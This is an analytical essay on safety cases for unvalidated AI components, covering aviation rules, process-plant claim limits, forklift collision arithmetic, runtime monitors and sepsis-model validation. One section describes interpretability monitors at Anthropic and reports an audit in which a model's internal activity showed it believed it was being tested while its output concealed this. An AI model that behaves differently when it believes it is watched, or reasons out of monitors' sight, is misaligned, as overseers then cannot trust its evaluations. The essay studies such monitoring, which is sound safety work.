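EASA's Issue 02 excludes Level 3, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and models that keep learning in service. It also limits how critical the component may be. For supervised learning, which trains on examples labelled with correct answers, EASA will initially accept nothing above level C in aircraft, where a failure could have major but not hazardous or catastrophic effects. For unsupervised learning, which has no such labels, the limit is level D. EASA's stated reason is that acceptable ways of showing compliance with some of the more demanding objectives are not yet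 available.

EASA is turning its guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025, it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which it describes as responding to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems with detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and both supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025).

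A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this general framework to each area of aviation. It does not appear to have come out yet. In September, EASA (2026) gave aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific an overview of recent work that did not mention this proposal but did include a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, dated 3 June 2026. EASA says Issue 03 extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3.

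Industry is writing a matching standard, which SAE International calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. The 2025 draft covers only supervised models that stop learning before deployment and, in aircraft, only functions up to assurance level C. For air traffic systems on the ground, the draft goes one assurance level higher than EASA's Issue 02 would initially accept, so following it might not be enough for EASA approval.

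The first ballot on the draft of ED-324 produced about 1,800 comments. At the time, SAE International and EUROCAE aimed to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026 and supporting documents due in June 2027.

### What a first release could meet

The camera vendor could meet many of these requirements before the first truck goes into service, given time and money but without new scientific research. It can define the intended use and operating conditions, analyse the hazards, derive a limit per crossing, and design the data around the risks. It can also freeze the model, keep the verification images away from the developers, and report the miss rate with a confidence bound for each important group of workers.

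The dosing filter's vendor could do less. It can list the medicines and patient groups the filter covers, have pharmacists write new test questions, and keep the language model at a fixed version. The new questions are unlikely to have been in the training data word for word, so they provide some of the independence between training and test data that the vendor cannot check directly. The vendor cannot show that the training data were complete or accurately labelled.

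Some requirements have no generally accepted method of compliance for either component. Nobody can trace a large network's parameters to individual safety requirements, or show that a test set covers everything the model will meet. TR 5469 calls robustness a difficult problem, and existing mathematical guarantees are hard to extend to large networks. Explanations of a model's decisions can help engineers find errors, but understanding some layers of a network is not enough to justify its behaviour, because the others may do something unexpected.

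If the camera has passed its tests only in good light and at low speed, the vendor can limit its claim to those conditions, but then something other than the model has to keep the truck within them.

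## Limiting how much safety depends on the component

When safety engineers cannot validate a part, they often change the system around it so that less depends on it. For example, a light sensor that slows the forklift in dim aisles could keep it within the conditions the vendor tested, and an engineer could validate the sensor without understanding the vision model. Engineers can give the unvalidated part no credit in the safety case, cap its credit, isolate it so that its failure cannot disable other safeguards, or put a validated guard around it. A cautious forklift design would probably combine isolation and a guard with either no credit or capped credit.

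### No credit

Giving the camera no credit means writing the safety case as if the camera were absent. If the driver, the brakes, the speed limit and the marked walkways already keep the risk tolerable, the vendor does not have to show how many people the camera detects. The vendor must still show that the camera adds little danger, since a false stop can throw the load. The older safeguards, including the driver's attention, must also work as well as before.

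This position is easy to defend, but it does not help where the existing safeguards fall short. In the earlier example, the driver fails to react at about five crossings a year. The person usually steps clear, but suppose one in 250 of these crossings ends in a collision and the company's target is 0.001 collisions per truck per year. The current rate is then 0.02, so the warehouse has to reduce the risk by a factor of 20. Without credit for the camera, the whole reduction has to come from other measures.

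### Two limits from process plants

IEC 61511, the version of IEC 61508 for process plants, has rules for giving limited credit to equipment not developed as a safety system. A plant's basic process control system keeps flows, temperatures and pressures within their normal ranges. Engineers do not usually develop it to a safety integrity level (SIL), but they often program protective actions into it.

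Ed Marszal, who heads the consultancy Kenexis and has contributed to the American committee on process safety systems since 1994, gives the example of a furnace that heats liquid flowing through tubes. If the flow stops, the tubes can overheat and burst. A separate safety system can put out the flame, but restarting the furnace is slow and costly, so many operators have the control system turn the flame down to a minimum first. Under Clause 9.3.2, they can claim that this layer reduces the risk by a factor of at most 10.

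That figure is a claim limit, the most risk reduction a safety argument may credit to a component, whatever its measured performance. Control systems may perform better than this limit. A table from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) gives their failure probabilities as between 0.1 and 0.01, but lists 0.1 as the value for screening.

Clause 8.2.2 covers the opposite case, where the control system causes the danger, for instance when a faulty control loop shuts a valve. Analysts may not assume that the control system fails dangerously less often than 10⁻⁵ times per hour, or about once in 11 years of continuous running. In the Kenexis account, Marszal admits that this limit is pessimistic. At that rate, a small plant with 100 control loops would have a dangerous failure almost every month, which does not match experience.

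Marszal gives two reasons for accepting the figure anyway. First, the SIL 1 band for continuous operation starts at 10⁻⁵, so anyone who assumes a lower rate is claiming SIL 1 without doing the work that SIL 1 requires. Second, plants tend to change control loops without the formal review that safety systems get, and the resulting human errors do not appear in hardware failure data. The tenfold cap is at the same boundary, because SIL 1 begins at a risk reduction factor of 10.

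A plant can claim the tenfold credit only if the protective layer addresses the specific hazard and is independent of whatever started the trouble. The plant must also document the layer, test it at suitable intervals, protect it from tampering and control changes to it. If the equipment cannot achieve a factor of 10, the plant must claim less.

IEC wrote neither clause for neural networks or warehouses, so applying them to the camera is an analogy. It fits in that the camera also seems to work but lacks the development evidence for a SIL. A claimed factor of 10 or less is not a SIL claim, so Lundteigen's reading that the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 does not permit AI arguably does not apply. The analogy is weaker in that engineers have decades of failure data on control loops, whereas a vision model may miss far more than one person in ten in untested conditions. The warehouse would still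 need evidence for the factor of 10, which takes at least 29 representative crossings without a miss.

### The forklift calculation

Suppose tests in the warehouse put the camera's miss rate at 2%. By that figure, the camera cuts collisions by a factor of 50, from 0.02 a year to 0.0004, well below the target of 0.001. Under the cap, the warehouse may claim only a factor of 10, which leaves 0.002 collisions a year, twice the target. It therefore needs another measure. A barrier that halves the number of crossings would bring collisions down to 0.001 a year.

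The warehouse also has to count the harm the camera can cause. At the limit of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, a truck that runs 4,000 hours a year has 0.04 false stops a year that are violent enough to throw the load. If one in 100 of those loads hits someone, the camera adds 0.0004 injuries a year. That brings the total to 0.0014, which exceeds the target if the target covers both kinds of accident. The warehouse may not assume a rate below 10⁻⁵, and if its own records show more violent stops, it has to use the recorded rate.

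### When the driver and the camera fail together

The calculation so far assumes that the camera performs equally well whether or not the driver reacts. Suppose instead that half the demands on the camera occur in darkness, where it misses 40% of people, and that it misses 2% elsewhere. Its average miss rate on demands is:

0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.21

The camera then reduces the risk by a factor of only 4.8, less than even the claimed tenfold reduction. Without the barrier, 0.0042 collisions a year remain, more than four times the target.

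The warehouse could easily overlook this. Suppose only five of the 50 crossings a year are in darkness. Over all crossings, the camera misses 0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.02, or 5.8% of people, which appears to support the tenfold claim. But the camera matters only when the driver fails to react. If the driver fails at half the dark crossings and at one in 18 of the others, half of the crossings where the camera matters are dark. The 5.8% figure therefore understates how often the camera misses people when it is needed.

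Darkness here is a common cause, a single condition that makes two safeguards fail together. Adding a second camera does not remove it. Suppose each camera misses 21% of people over all demands and 40% in darkness. In darkness, both cameras miss 0.40 × 0.40, or 16%, even if they otherwise fail independently. The combined miss rate over all demands is about 8%, which gives a risk reduction factor of about 12. If the warehouse instead multiplied the two overall rates, it would get a miss rate of 4.4% and a factor of 23, overstating the protection. If both models fail to recognise the same workers, the second camera adds even less.

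| Assumption | Risk reduction factor | Collisions per truck per year |
|---|---|---|
| No credit for the camera | 1 | 0.02 |
| 2% miss rate at face value | 50 | 0.0004 |
| Claim capped at 10 | 10 | 0.002 |
| 21% miss rate on actual demands | 4.8 | 0.0042 |
| Two cameras, wrongly treated as independent | 23 | 0.0009 |
| Two cameras, both affected by darkness | 12 | 0.0016 |

Better lamps address the cause. If they make the dark crossings like the others, the driver fails to react about 2.8 times a year instead of five, and collisions without the camera fall to 0.011 a year. The camera then misses about 2%. With the tenfold reduction claimed for the camera and the effect of the barrier, collisions fall to about 0.0006 a year. Thrown loads add 0.0004 injuries, for a total of just under 0.001 a year. The lamps by themselves reduce collisions by less than a factor of two, but the warehouse could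 not defend the tenfold claim without them.

Analysts can look for common causes with a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back through the combinations of events that could produce it. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, applied one to an automated parking system that brakes when a neural network detects an obstacle. They linked detection to light, rain and fog, braking to the road surface, and both to speed, which makes speed a common cause. They fed live measurements of such conditions into a statistical model that estimates how far to trust the detector at that moment. A forklift could slow down when such an estimate is low, but this would help only with conditions that the analysts had listed and it could measure.

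### Isolation

A camera given no safety credit can still make the truck more dangerous by interfering with the original safeguards. For example, the vision software might flood the truck's internal network with messages and delay the signal from the driver's brake pedal. Isolation means designing the truck to prevent such interference. The camera could have its own computer and power supply, with a single connection through which it can send a signal to brake harder but can never release the brake. The warehouse could then test that connection thoroughly without knowing how the model works.

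IEC 61511 has rules for safeguards that share equipment. In the furnace example, one control system could contain the flow loop whose failure starts the trouble, the alarm that alerts the operator and the function that turns down the flame. Strict independence would let analysts count only one of these. According to Kenexis, the committee found that too restrictive and settled on two. If a failure of the control system starts the trouble, analysts may credit one protective layer in that system; otherwise, they may credit two. The layers must be separate enough from each other and from the initial failure to preserve the claimed risk reduction. Marszal also warns that a standby copy of a controller does not count as redundancy. A copy that runs the same program will repeat its design faults, as the backup unit on Ariane 5 did.

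The hospital's dosing filter has a similar problem if the vendor builds it on the same language model as the chat assistant. If the model has learned a tenfold error in the dose of a rare medicine, the assistant will write the wrong dose and the filter may accept it for the same reason. AIChE credits a control system as a protective layer only if it is not associated with the event that started the trouble. By that rule, the filter would get no credit against errors it shares with the assistant, however well it catches dangerous drafts pharmacists wrote to test it. A filter built on a different model might share fewer errors with the assistant, but many models learn from similar text, so the hospital would still have to test for shared errors.

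### A simple guard around a complex function

Runtime assurance lets designers use a complex component without validating everything it does, because a simpler component takes over before the complex one can cause harm. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s. It has three parts: a complex controller that normally runs the machine, a simple, validated backup controller, and a monitor that switches between them. ASTM International's standard F3269 applies the idea to aircraft systems that contain complex functions.

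Suppose an AI system drives the forklift. A separate monitor uses a laser scanner to measure the distance to the nearest object ahead, and ordinary code to compare it with the distance the truck needs to stop. At two metres a second, the truck takes three metres to stop, and a scanner delay of a tenth of a second adds 0.2 metres, so the monitor has to brake when an object is 3.2 metres away. If it waited until the AI had plainly made a mistake, the truck might not have room to stop. Engineers can validate the scanner, the calculation and the brake without knowing anything about the AI driver, because the monitor stops the truck whatever the AI does.

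*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that guards can be simple, using the example of a nuclear reactor. The reactor's protection system does not need a detailed model of the core, because a few measurements of flow, temperature, pressure and nuclear activity show whether the reactor is still in a safe region. The paper recommends a guard where correct results are hard to produce but easier to check. A highly assured guard can improve both the safety of the system and people's confidence in the assessment.

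They are less sure about diversity, which means developing a second component independently and comparing its results with the first's. Diversity almost certainly makes a system more reliable, but it is hard to work out by how much, because both components may fail on the same inputs. They conclude that it probably increases safety significantly but increases confidence in the system rather less. For example, the value of the forklift's second camera depends on how closely its failures correlate with the first camera's, which a warehouse would struggle to measure.

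Bloomfield and Rushby think machine-learned components need either a guard or a diverse second component, because testing from the outside gives very low confidence. They found no mention of these architectures in the company and national AI safety frameworks they examined. Those frameworks relied on adjusting the model itself, which Bloomfield and Rushby compare to a "fox guarding the henhouse". The criticism is fair for critical uses, because the same training that failed to prevent a fault would also have to correct it.

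The hospital could use such a guard if the assistant put the medicine, amount, unit, route and patient's weight in separate fields. Ordinary code would check each dose against limits that pharmacists had approved and refuse to display any dose outside them. The language-model filter would then be an extra check on free text, such as advice to "double the usual dose". The code would still not detect a permitted dose of the wrong medicine.

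### When the guard is the unvalidated part

In the Simplex design, a complex component runs the machine and a simple one protects people from it. The forklift instead has a driver running the machine and relies on a complex, unvalidated component, the camera brake, to protect people. If the driver fails to react and the camera also misses someone, nothing else will stop the truck. The safety argument for Simplex, that the complex component can do anything without causing harm, therefore doesn't apply to the camera brake.

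The vendor could try adding a validated monitor to check the camera. To catch a person the camera missed, the monitor would have to detect that person itself, and anything that could do this reliably could replace the camera. A laser scanner could replace it if the truck stopped for every object, but then the truck would halt in any aisle full of pallets. The vendor used a vision model because the truck has to distinguish people from pallets.

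A guard can still check the conditions the camera needs, such as enough light, a clean lens and fresh images, and slow the truck to walking pace when one of them is not met. These checks do not reveal a kneeling worker whom the model fails to recognise in good light.

A guard can also limit what the camera can do. A validated limiter in the brake could halve the strongest deceleration the camera can trigger, which makes a false stop less likely to throw the load. The stopping distance from two metres a second would then double to six metres, the distance at which a person comes into view in the earlier example. To stop within three metres again, the truck would have to slow to about 1.4 metres a second. So runtime assurance can handle the camera's false stops, with some loss of speed, but it does much less about the camera's misses.

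### A monitor for a pedestrian detector

Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, used a driving simulator to test a monitor on a detector much like the camera. The detector identified pedestrians and was based on YOLOv4, an existing object-detection network. Their system, the Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment (FAME), turns a safety rule written in a formal language into a small program that checks the detector's output. The rule was that anything the detector classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead must have a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of images. The monitor needed less than 0.1% as much processing time as the detector.

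The tests covered 200 scenarios. In 100 ordinary ones, the monitor raised no false alarms. In the other 100, which included rain, fog, glare and partly hidden pedestrians, the detector failed in 31 without any sign of trouble, and the monitor flagged 29 of those failures, or 93.5%. In one scenario, a low sun blinded the camera and the detector lost a nearby pedestrian for 12 images in a row. The monitor had been tracking the pedestrian and raised an alarm when the pedestrian disappeared from the detector's output.

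That detection rate probably overstates how well the monitor would protect people. Yang and Wang counted failures by checking the detector's output against the same rule the monitor enforced, so the result is partly just evidence that the monitor implemented its rule. The rule also starts from objects the detector has classified as pedestrians, so it might miss a person the detector never recognises.

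In both failures that the monitor missed, the detector confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang attribute this to a gap in the specification and suggest adding a rule that the detector must never label a real pedestrian as a statue. A simulator can check that rule because it has a record of which objects are pedestrians. A monitor on a truck would have to identify the pedestrians itself, which is the task it is supposed to check.

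Even without these problems, 29 detections out of 31 are too few to support a tenfold claim, which requires a miss rate of at most 10%. At 95% confidence, the monitor's miss rate could be as high as 19%. Yang and Wang calculate that the monitor could raise false alarms in up to 3.6% of ordinary runs. They did not test whether the vehicle would brake in time after an alarm, and they state that their evidence comes from one simulator, one detector and one family of rules.

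They also suggest that a monitor developed to automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) B, together with a verified way of reaching a safe state, could support an AI component with an ASIL D function. ISO 26262 allows developers to split an ASIL D requirement into two independent ASIL B parts, but an unvalidated model cannot serve as one of them. If the model does not count toward the requirement, the monitor and the safe-state mechanism have to meet ASIL D themselves.

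FAME still seems useful for catching a detector that flickers or loses someone it has already found. It is limited mainly by the rule it enforces, and aviation has had the same difficulty with requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to verify software against its safety requirements. Investigators have traced the software-related accidents to wrong or incomplete requirements.

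### Monitors that read a model's internal activity

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs some monitors in production that its interpretability team says are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The monitors are based on interpretability tools, which examine what happens inside a neural network. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the tools used here, which translate a model's internal activity into text.

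*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents one such translation method, the natural language autoencoder, which is built from two copies of the model under study. One copy turns a list of internal numbers into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the numbers from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward truthful descriptions. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases where the model's internal activity indicated that it believed it was being tested, although its output did not mention this. The researchers checked these findings with other methods.

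Anthropic has a reason to run monitors of a model's internal activity before those monitors are reliable. Lindsey expects that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems in future, because models are doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. This trend would weaken monitors that read text but not necessarily those that read internal activity, so the two kinds may fail on different occasions.

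By Bloomfield and Rushby's reasoning, that diversity should improve safety more than it improves confidence. The two monitors may also share weaknesses, since both examine the same model and the autoencoder starts as copies of it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood. Anthropic can use its monitors as an additional check, but it would have little basis for claiming in a safety case that they reduce risk even tenfold. To justify that claim, it would need to know how often the monitors miss problems that its other safeguards let through.

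## The argument that an unvalidated safety tool is better than none

A monitor that earns no credit in a safety case may still catch problems that everyone else has missed. Supporters of early release apply this reasoning to unvalidated safety components in general. An imperfect camera brake will stop some trucks that would have hit someone, so keeping it off the trucks until testing is complete may be the more dangerous choice. Their argument has five premises:

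1. The tool prevents some harm.
2. It creates no new hazard of comparable size.
3. It does not weaken or replace existing safeguards.
4. Its users are told its limits.
5. Waiting for validation costs lives.

The conclusion is that early release is justified. The first three premises together mean that people are safer with the tool than without it. The fifth premise depends on those three, because people die because of a delay only if the tool would have saved them.

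### Premise 1: the tool prevents some harm

Some AI aids help. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard reading of breast scans. AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds were no more common with AI support, though the trial did not measure deaths.

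However, the trial is itself validation evidence. An untested tool can look just as promising, as the Epic Sepsis Model did. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, released the model in 2018. It scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

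*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested Epic's model on 27,697 patients with 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without sepsis, was 0.63. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026), which pooled three outside studies and got 0.65. Part of the gap comes from how sepsis was defined. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes to define sepsis.

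*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier research in which the model, at standard alert thresholds, caught 33% of sepsis cases among admitted patients and 12% of its alerts were correct. At those rates, if 7% of stays involve sepsis, the model would raise an alert in nearly one stay in five.

An alert about a patient whom doctors are already treating prevents no harm, so the benefit of a model that catches a third of cases depends on how many of them it catches before the staff do.

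Epic released a revised model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, better than the original at every site. When they counted only scores from before clinicians first acted on a suspicion of sepsis, the range was still 0.80 to 0.90. In the cases it caught, the model typically flagged sepsis 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians did, depending on the site. That is enough time to help some patients, but the study did not measure patient outcomes.

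The improved model still raises many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis in the next 12 hours. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 to 37 across the four systems, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get very different results.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the revised model on 31,951 hospital stays while staff could not see its scores. The model had an AUC of 0.86 when judged by each patient's highest score, which is the usual method. When the researchers checked, hour by hour, whether sepsis followed a high score within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Many hospitals mute repeat alerts to reduce the burden on staff.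 When the researchers simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing, probably because early false alerts caused later true ones to be muted.

They tested the general version of the model, whereas the four health systems had each tuned theirs to local data and got 0.75 to 0.85 over a 12-hour window. Whether the model prevents harm therefore depends partly on how each hospital sets it up, and the developer cannot validate that for them.

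### Missing validation and recalls

Missing validation predicts trouble in AI medical devices, which it would not do if untested tools usually worked. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had cleared, nearly all by a route that does not require prospective tests on people. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, some several times, for a total of 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

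This correlation cannot show that testing would have prevented the recalls. Companies that test their devices may also design them more carefully. Users also have more chances to find a fault in a widely sold device. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The analysis adjusted for company type but not for sales. Some manufacturers may also have done tests they did not report publicly. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

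A later study found a weaker link. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026) followed 903 devices, of which manufacturers recalled 43. Devices with missing information about clinical studies had a recall rate 1.39 times as high, but the 95% credible interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no effect. Missing validation looks like a warning sign of uncertain strength. Neither study compared patients who had a device with patients who had none, which is the comparison needed to assess premise 1.

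### Premise 2: no comparable new hazard

This premise is often the easiest to defend, because the harm a tool can cause depends largely on what actions it can take. For example, a camera that only sounds a buzzer cannot throw a load.

The camera brake can throw a load, but the risk is small on the earlier figures. If the camera reduces collisions tenfold, it prevents 0.018 collisions per truck per year and adds 0.0004 injuries from thrown loads. This balance depends heavily on false stops, though. At the earlier rate of one injury per 100 thrown loads, 1.8 thrown loads per truck per year would cancel the benefit. A camera that makes one false stop per 80-hour week makes 50 a year, so it would do more harm than good if more than about 4% of those stops threw the load.

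The Boeing 737 MAX is a well-known case of a protective function that became a hazard. The aircraft's larger engines changed how it handled at steep nose-up angles, where a wing can stall and lose lift. Boeing added MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor showed too steep an angle. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and in October 2018 and March 2019 false readings triggered it repeatedly until the pilots lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

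MCAS was conventional software that had passed certification, so the case is not evidence about AI or about skipping validation. It is relevant because the safety system itself created the danger. Checking only how often MCAS would fail to act when needed would not have revealed that danger. The camera vendor would have the same gap in its testing if it measured only how often the system failed to detect people.

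Software can also fail in many vehicles at once. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, point out that a defective update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company withdrew it. A bad update to the camera could affect every truck in a fleet on the same morning, whereas drivers' lapses are mostly unconnected.

### Premise 3: existing safeguards stay as strong

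The better a safety tool is, the more over-reliance it can offset. Suppose it misses a fraction m of the cases that its users miss. People are worse off with the tool once its users fail more than 1 ÷ m times as often as before. A camera that misses one person in ten would leave people no worse off even if the driver failed ten times as often, which in the forklift example means at every crossing. A sepsis alert that misses 67% of cases does net harm once staff overlook cases 1.5 times as often. The formula ignores false alarms and assumes that m stays the same as users' habits change. With an unvalidated tool, nobody knows m well enough to say how much over-reliance is safe.

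Recent experiments suggest that people rely on AI advice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors handled 260 difficult simulated consultations, randomly assigned to have an AI assistant or not. The doctors' lists of up to three diagnoses included a correct one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it.

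In the study's consultations where the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched that suggestion 55.8% of the time when the assistant displayed it and 38.8% of the time when it stayed hidden. The hidden suggestions are a useful control because a hard case can mislead the doctor and the model in the same way. The difference was not statistically significant, and at least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant. Still, a tool could plausibly improve average performance while leading some doctors to repeat its errors.

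*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a larger simulation with 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI advice made participants about ten times as likely to make an accurate decision, but incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were without AI.

The harm from over-reliance may continue after a tool is withdrawn. Sánchez describes a before-and-after study of colonoscopy in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before AI became routine and in 22.4% afterwards. Something else may have changed in the meantime, so this is weak evidence of lost skill. If the effect is real, withdrawing a bad tool would not immediately restore the earlier level of safety.

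Users may instead stop paying attention to a tool that raises too many false alarms. Devices in adult intensive care produce about 820 alarms per patient per day, and more than 80% need no action, according to *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed 48 studies of alerts and found mainly negative effects in 30. Staff ignored alarms, including some that could signal real deterioration, and sometimes disabled them. Forklift drivers could similarly learn to ignore the truck's other warnings if a buzzer sounds for every pallet.

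Most of this evidence concerns conventional alarms. In *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI* (2026), all 14 participants from a cardiothoracic intensive care setting raised alarm fatigue as a concern about introducing AI, not as a measured effect. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) suggests the opposite could happen, with busy staff accepting accurate AI alerts automatically, and calls for research on it.

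Good design can limit both problems. If the camera brakes only after the driver has failed to, and makes few false stops, the driver has little reason to rely on it or be annoyed by it. The warehouse would still have to check that drivers keep looking.

### Premise 4: users know the limits

Knowing a tool's specific limits can be useful. Epic warns hospitals that the revised sepsis model's scores are unreliable in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. Wong and colleagues report that about 30% of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan met the criteria within that period. A hospital that knows this can keep its own checks in place for the first hour.

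But a vendor can disclose only the limits it knows, and much of the purpose of validation is to find the rest. Hospitals that relied on Epic's figures for the original model had inaccurate expectations of how it would perform on their patients. A general warning that the camera "may not detect all persons" would be true, but the driver would not learn from it to watch for kneeling workers.

Knowing that a tool makes mistakes does not reliably protect people from them either. Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong advice misled even physicians trained in AI literacy. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, which violates premise 4. After the first crash, Boeing reminded pilots of a procedure for handling unwanted nose-down movements, but the second crash happened less than five months later.

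Warnings to users also do little to protect other people at risk. The driver can read the camera's instructions, but a worker who steps out from behind a pallet probably has not seen them and has not agreed to be part of a test of the brake.

### Premise 5: waiting costs lives

Two researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, gave this premise its best-known quantitative support. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves built a model that compares road deaths in futures with and without automated vehicles. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 futures they examined:

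| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Year of introduction | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at introduction | 10% safer than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
| Later improvement | About 90% safer by 2035 | Little left to gain |
| Time until 80% of miles are automated | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

*The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) estimated that releasing self-driving cars early would save 520,000 more lives than waiting, even though the public would adopt them more slowly. Early release also saved more lives in most of the 500 modelled futures in the near term, and in all of them in the long term. Waiting could produce a similar death toll only if the cars improved quickly without widespread use, which Kalra and Groves considered implausible.

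These results depend on assumptions that the model's user supplies. Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that the model does not predict how quickly people will adopt the cars or how quickly the cars will improve. Kalra also warned that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life over time. She thought the right time to release the cars was probably when they were somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

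For unvalidated components, the most important assumption is that the cars are 10% safer when they are released. RAND acknowledged that nobody had an accepted method for establishing this. Suppose a car has a 70% chance of being 10% safer than a human driver and a 30% chance of being 30% more dangerous. Its expected effect is a 2% increase in harm (0.3 × 30 − 0.7 × 10), although it is probably safer. RAND's model supports releasing a car that someone has already shown to be better than a human driver, without waiting for it to be nearly perfect, but it gives much less support to releasing a car before anyone knows whether it is better.

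Koopman and Widen add that early experience may not settle the question. There is about one death per 74 million miles driven on American roads, and robotaxi companies had driven perhaps one to three million miles each when the paper appeared. They also describe a "risk subsidy", in which a new car looks safer because of its automatic emergency brakes while its automated driving makes it more dangerous. In one analysis they cite, early users of an automation feature crashed an estimated 11% more often with it on than with it off, though their cars were still safer than the average American vehicle.

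A technology that lowers total deaths may also shift risk from one group to another. Koopman and Widen quote another researcher's example of a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. People may reject such a vehicle even though it saves 900 lives overall. Early release can also expose today's road users to extra risk for the benefit of future ones.

The harm from delaying the forklift camera depends on the size of the fleet. If the camera delivers its tenfold reduction, a year's delay would lead to about 0.1 extra collisions at a warehouse with six trucks and about 180 for a vendor with 10,000 trucks. The larger number is a serious reason to hurry. But those 10,000 trucks would also have about 1,370 crossings a day, so the vendor could collect 299 within hours by installing cameras in shadow mode, where they record when they would have braked but don't control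 the brake. Reviewing the images and finding enough kneeling workers would take longer, but a vendor with a large fleet can often shorten the wait instead of skipping the test.

The history of the Epic model partly supports the claim that release speeds up learning, because the revised version addressed problems that outside researchers had found in the original. But the Tufts researchers evaluated the revised version without showing its scores to clinical staff, so some of the learning did not require live alerts. More than 100 organisations were also still using the original model in August 2025, according to Wong and colleagues. Early release can also make later validation harder. Wong and colleagues would have liked to test both versions silently side by side but could not, because the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

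### The British duty to reduce risk

British employers must reduce risks to health and safety "so far as is reasonably practicable", so the argument for early release can become a legal one. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. As HSE interprets the case, an employer may reject a safety measure on those grounds only if the money, time and trouble are grossly disproportionate to the benefit. For existing equipment, the comparison starts from the present situation, which in the warehouse is a forklift with no camera.

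Suppose a collision costs £200,000 on average, counting the harm to the victim. Preventing 0.018 collisions per truck each year is then worth £3,600. If the camera costs £5,000 a year, the ratio of cost to benefit is about 1.4. HSE sets no fixed limit on this ratio, but 1.4 hardly looks grossly disproportionate, so the employer might have to fit the camera. The employer could not object that it lacked the money, because HSE disregards a company's ability to pay.

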